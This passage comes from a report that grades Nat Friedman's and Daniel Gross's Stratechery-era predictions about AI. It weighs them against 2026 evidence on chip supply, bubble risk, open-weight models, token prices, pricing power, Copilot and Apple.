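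Thompson's explanation is that TSMC has no close rival in advanced processors, so it can wait to expand. Almost all of a chip factory's costs come from building and equipping it, so leaving it half empty saves little. In memory chips, three companies keep overbuilding despite this risk, because each knows that the others will expand if it doesn't. Thompson told John Collison in Stratechery's January 2026 interview that he expected a massive shortage around 2029. TSMC had become more confident by April, when it raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast to above 30%, according to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026).

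Friedman deserves a little credit for not being persuaded that a glut was something to worry about.

Gross also said that Apple was the only company in the world that could "book out more of TSMC than Nvidia can". This was reasonable in 2024, because Apple had long been TSMC's largest customer and had reserved most of the capacity of TSMC's newest production process in 2023. By early 2026 Nvidia had overtaken Apple, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is the De Facto Brake on the AI Buildout*. Gross's claim was partly right. He was talking about what Apple could do, and Apple may still have the money to outbid Nvidia. But he offered this as a reason to expect Apple to do well in AI, and so far Nvidia has made more use of TSMC's factories.

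Groq, a startup that designs chips for fast inference, came up in the February 2024 interview. Thompson had written a week earlier that its chips were expensive and might not scale. In January 2026, Thompson's *Groq* described Nvidia licensing the startup's technology and hiring most of its staff, which suggests that Nvidia valued the design. What Friedman and Gross said about Groq is behind the paywall, so neither is graded on it.

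### What would settle the bubble claim?

In June 2024, Friedman said of AI, "We're in a bubble, in my opinion, no question." He pointed to the size of the funding rounds and the amount of capital AI companies needed. But he thought the boom was justified, and that bubbles are good for everyone except the investors who lose money in them. His example was Webvan, a grocery delivery company that went bust after spending heavily on automated warehouses. Some of its staff later founded Kiva Systems, whose robots Amazon now uses in its warehouses.

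Gross agreed that it was logical to believe in a bubble and that many people would "lose their shirts", but he doubted it would be as bleak as 2000. The telecoms companies of the 1990s built their networks before they had enough customers, and could do little to bring them in sooner. AI companies already had billions of people online and a clear demand for intelligence, so Gross thought the main risk was that they would fail to build good enough models. The bleakest comparison he could think of was self-driving cars, which arrived many years late.

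Thompson thought both men were too relaxed. If this was a bubble, he argued, the correction would probably overshoot as well.

A bubble usually means that prices are far above what the assets will ever earn. High spending doesn't prove that there is one, because the spending may earn a good return. Friedman's claim was about June 2024, so the fairest test is whether people who invested then do badly over something like the ten-year life of a venture fund, and it is too early to know that. A crash in 2027 would not be enough to prove him right, since prices could fall a long way from their 2026 level and still leave those investors with a profit.

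A similar question applies to the data centres. If the $740 billion planned for 2026 buys assets that last six years on average, the companies would need to earn about $123 billion a year from them to get their money back, on top of the cost of electricity, staff and interest. They would also need to earn back what they spend in 2027. Not all of this has to come from AI, because Amazon's figure includes its shopping business, but most of the increase does.

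The strongest evidence for Friedman's side is about debt. In June 2024 he said that none of the big technology companies had made "an existential bet" on AI. That is harder to say now that five of them, including Oracle, have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending as of late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), and the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) quoted the Bank's description of AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures,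 even after recent falls.

Gross's forecast can't be judged yet either, though his reasoning about demand has held up well. The telecoms bust came when supply far exceeded demand, whereas in 2026 customers are waiting for chips. TSMC's caution may have kept the boom from becoming more dangerous by limiting how many data centres companies could build. TSMC expects to add a lot of capacity in 2028 and 2029. If demand has slowed by then, the technology companies could have both a glut of chips and heavy debt, which would be much closer to what happened in 2000.

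## Were they right about open models, prices, startups and Apple?

### Too few products

In October 2022, Friedman thought AI research was far ahead of AI products. He had left GitHub expecting there would be a wave of people building on the new models, "and then there kind of wasn't". He called this a capability overhang, a gap between what existing models can do and what products use. Stratechery quoted him as saying that one cause was that AI startups were copying OpenAI, then somewhere between a startup and a research lab, and earning prestige from "publishing and citations, not customers and products".

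OpenAI's experience supports him. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that people had built real businesses on GPT-3 in only one category, copywriting. ChatGPT then launched on GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the GPT-4 model OpenAI had already trained, and many people expected it to flop. It had over 100 million users within weeks. Most of what made it new was the chat window and some extra training in conversation, so it is a clear example of an overhang. It is also slightly awkward for Friedman, because the hit came from the lab he thought startups should stop copying.

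In June 2024 Friedman still found it "really shocking" how little had happened. He knew of dozens of AI startups making more than $50 million, but not 100. He thought most of the first wave of founders had been researchers, and that the best product people had been busy elsewhere and were only now arriving. Gross said the three men could sit on the podcast and come up with five billion-dollar companies that nobody had started.

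Startups don't have to publish their revenue, so nobody can say exactly how many have passed $50 million since then. The most successful are far beyond it:

- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Friedman invested in 2023.
- ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, ended 2025 at more than $330 million. Friedman and Gross co-led its 2023 funding round with Andreessen Horowitz.

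Gross compared AI with mobile, where the first few groups of startups "were actually not that great" and Uber and Instacart took three or four years to appear. He was partly right. Cursor passed $1 billion three years after ChatGPT came out, so patience was good advice. But both companies on this list began in 2022 and had products on sale in 2023, so strong AI startups appeared sooner than his comparison implied, although they weren't large yet.

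Gross also said in June 2024 that if AI progress stopped that day, people could still make "awesome stuff" with the models they had, and Friedman agreed completely. Progress didn't stop, so this is untested. The biggest new business since then has been agents that write code, which needed much better models than the ones available at the time. So product design was probably less of a bottleneck in June 2024 than Friedman thought.

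### Open-weight models

This report doesn't grade Friedman and Gross on open-weight models because it lacks a public forecast to judge. Their first interview took place two months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. Stratechery's public summary lists "where Stable Diffusion came from" among the subjects, but what they said about it is behind the paywall. The public text of the later interviews contains no forecast about open-weight models.

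Friedman did talk about open models in *Nat Friedman*, a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether AI laboratories would manage to keep their methods secret. Friedman expected secrets to have "a relatively short half-life", because they were fairly simple, researchers were used to publishing, and Californian employers can't stop staff from leaving for a competitor. He thought it was probably better for more people to be able to tinker with the models of the time, but he was increasingly worried about accidents and misuse in the long run.

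His forecast about secrets has held up well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between a public closed model first reaching a given score on a general index of ability and the release of the weights of each open model with the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
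| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be longer, since labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

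Raschka's figures show no steady trend, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found one using a different measure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they divided the history of LLMs into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and found that the time open models took to match the first closed model of each era halved from one era to the next. They also argued that almost nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that customers were paying Anthropic for.

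Friedman's reasons explain less of this than one might expect, because most of the catching up has happened in China, where Californian employment law doesn't matter. Cloutier and colleagues point instead to reverse engineering and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

When Friedman spoke, the leading open models came mostly from Western companies. His example was Meta's LLaMA, which he had just got running on his laptop. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. That shortage gives Moonshot a practical reason to release its models' weights, since other companies can then run the models on their own chips.

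### Did prices fall by 90% a year?

Friedman told Thompson in June 2024 that prices were "going to keep dropping 90% per year" while models kept improving. At that rate, something that costs $10 today costs $1 in a year and 10 cents in two:

price after *n* years = starting price × 0.1ⁿ

Companies sell access to models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word on average. These are the prices per million tokens for the model's input (what the user sends) and its output:

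| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 mini matched or beat GPT-4o on tests of intelligence. So a customer satisfied with GPT-4o could get the same ability for about 90% less within a year, almost exactly as Friedman had said. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, which means a drop of at least 89% a year.

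But a customer who always used the best model saved almost nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on one widely used index in October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and it cost about as much per token as GPT-4o had in 2024. If the best model's price had fallen by 90% a year, a million input tokens would have cost about 2 cents. Reasoning models also generate a lot of text before they answer, so the bill for a single question may well have gone up.

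Friedman's forecast was partly right. It was correct about the price of a fixed level of ability, which is what matters for a product that already works. But many of the most valuable products, such as coding agents, need a model close to the best.

### Pricing power

Friedman correctly expected three to five companies to stay close together at the top. He named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, X and Meta. On the index Willison cites, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Meta and X have dropped out of the top group, and Moonshot has joined it.

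The best evidence against Friedman is more recent. He said Apple would be in a harder position if one company's models became even twice as good as everyone else's. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about a twofold lead, but on only one test, and OpenAI has since released a newer model.

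Friedman concluded that none of these companies would have pricing power, the ability to charge more than competitors without losing customers. So far this looks wrong. Anthropic charged twice as much for Opus 5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro or OpenAI for GPT-6.1 Sol, and its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Models only a few points apart on an index can differ greatly in how much work they get done, and customers seem willing to pay for the difference. The chip shortage probably helps keep prices up too, because a laboratory with no spare computing capacity gains little by undercutting the others.

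OpenAI's finances look more like what Friedman had in mind. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) put its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, so OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in. That doesn't prove its prices are too low, since OpenAI spends much of the money developing its next models. Its revenue and Anthropic's also aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full.

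Cheap open models could still prove Friedman right. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the laboratories' profit margins, though the researchers are less worried themselves. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in March.

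### Copilot as the canary

Friedman suggested watching revenue from Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software (not the GitHub tool he had built), for early signs of trouble. Many companies were trying it because they were eager to use AI, and he thought it "would be tough" if they didn't like Copilot and it didn't grow.

It did grow, though not spectacularly. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had 15 million paid seats, out of about 450 million business subscriptions to its office software. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, roughly the "five or six billion" in Friedman's warning about $100 billion clusters. Large customers usually pay less.

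Friedman's warning is untested because Copilot's revenue grew. That revenue was also a less useful signal than he expected. Only about one in thirty of Microsoft's business subscribers had paid for Copilot, but spending on data centres rose sharply anyway. Anthropic alone was earning more than ten times as much from its models as Microsoft was from Copilot.

### The case for Apple

Stratechery listed "Apple's huge opportunity" among the subjects of the December 2022 interview. A month later, Thompson argued in Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five* that Apple could build good-enough image generation into its devices without paying for servers, because programmers had got Stable Diffusion running on an iPhone within weeks of its release.

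Gross said in June 2024 that he had long thought Apple had "a pretty strong hand to play". Much of his argument was about local models, which run on the user's device. He pointed out that a person at rest uses about 100 watts, a MacBook perhaps 80 and an iPhone about 10, so a laptop should have enough power for human-level work on simple tasks like summarising web pages. The comparison is loose because chips and brains don't do the same amount of work per watt. His economic argument was better. AI companies work hard to shrink each new model because they pay to run it, and the same methods eventually make it small enough for the customer's device.

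A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The iPhone 15 has 6 gigabytes of memory and the 15 Pro has 8, which is probably why Apple Intelligence ran only on the Pro. Friedman warned that keeping even a model of this size in memory would use a significant amount of energy.

Gross was right that local models would get good, at least on laptops. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model that runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, and said it performed about as well as o3-mini, a reasoning model from that January. The best open models are much too big for such a device. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

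Friedman liked Apple's plan because it didn't depend on local models being good straight away. A small model on the phone would act as a router, working out what the user wanted and then choosing among three options:

1. Handle the request on the phone, if necessary by using functions from other apps.
2. Send it to a larger Apple model in Apple's data centres.
3. Ask the user's permission to send it to ChatGPT.

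As local models improved, the router could keep more of the work on the phone.

He also made what he called a "bear statement", that Apple was betting on tool use, in which a model operates other software, while models had mostly been proven at generating text. Nobody had shown that tool use could be as reliable as Apple needed. In Apple's demonstration, a woman asked Siri, the company's voice assistant, when her mother's flight would land and where they were having dinner. Siri would have to find the answers in her messages and email and then check the flight. Thompson called the demonstration one of the best tech demos in years.

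In March 2025 Apple delayed those features. Craig Federighi, its head of software, said in June that the work needed more time to meet Apple's quality standard. Friedman's warning was right, and it is one of the better calls in the interview because he made it three days after a presentation that all three men had admired. It also fits Gross's story of the early project that Apple dropped, when Federighi came to Gross's office to console him.

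In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind the improved Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, a small fraction of what Google spends on data centres. Friedman had said that Apple could choose among several suppliers while it caught up. He was right about the choice of suppliers, but Apple's own models had not caught up by January 2026. The low price also suggests that his claim about pricing power holds better when the customer is Apple.

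Gross went further than Friedman. He said Apple would "probably dominate" if it could treat the best models as something like search and get them from partners. Apple has done that, but if he meant that it would dominate AI, he has been wrong so far. The prediction holds up much better if he meant that Apple wouldn't lose its customers because of AI, since iPhone revenue rose 23% in the last quarter of 2025, without the new Siri.

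### Does it take a miracle?

Gross thought that people rarely abandon the products that come with their phones and browsers, so a new consumer AI company would need "a miracle product". If none appeared, he thought investors should perhaps bet on Google, Apple and the other incumbents. His example of a miracle was Midjourney, which won users despite its plain interface because its pictures were so good. He wasn't sure whether ChatGPT was miraculous enough.

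Thompson guessed during the interview that ChatGPT had at least 100 million users. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). ChatGPT's lead is bigger than it looks, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once or twice.

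Gross's rule is too vague to grade. ChatGPT's success fits it if ChatGPT was a miracle, but his only test for a miracle was whether people leave their old products for it, so the rule can't fail. The numbers also don't show many people leaving. Most ChatGPT users presumably still have phones running Apple's or Google's software, and many probably use Gemini as well.

Gross and Friedman disagreed about Google. Gross called its use of language models in search "abysmal" after Google repeated false claims from Reddit comments. Friedman thought releasing flawed products was a mildly good sign, because it meant Google was no longer too cautious to ship anything. He correctly judged that the company was "still very much in the game".
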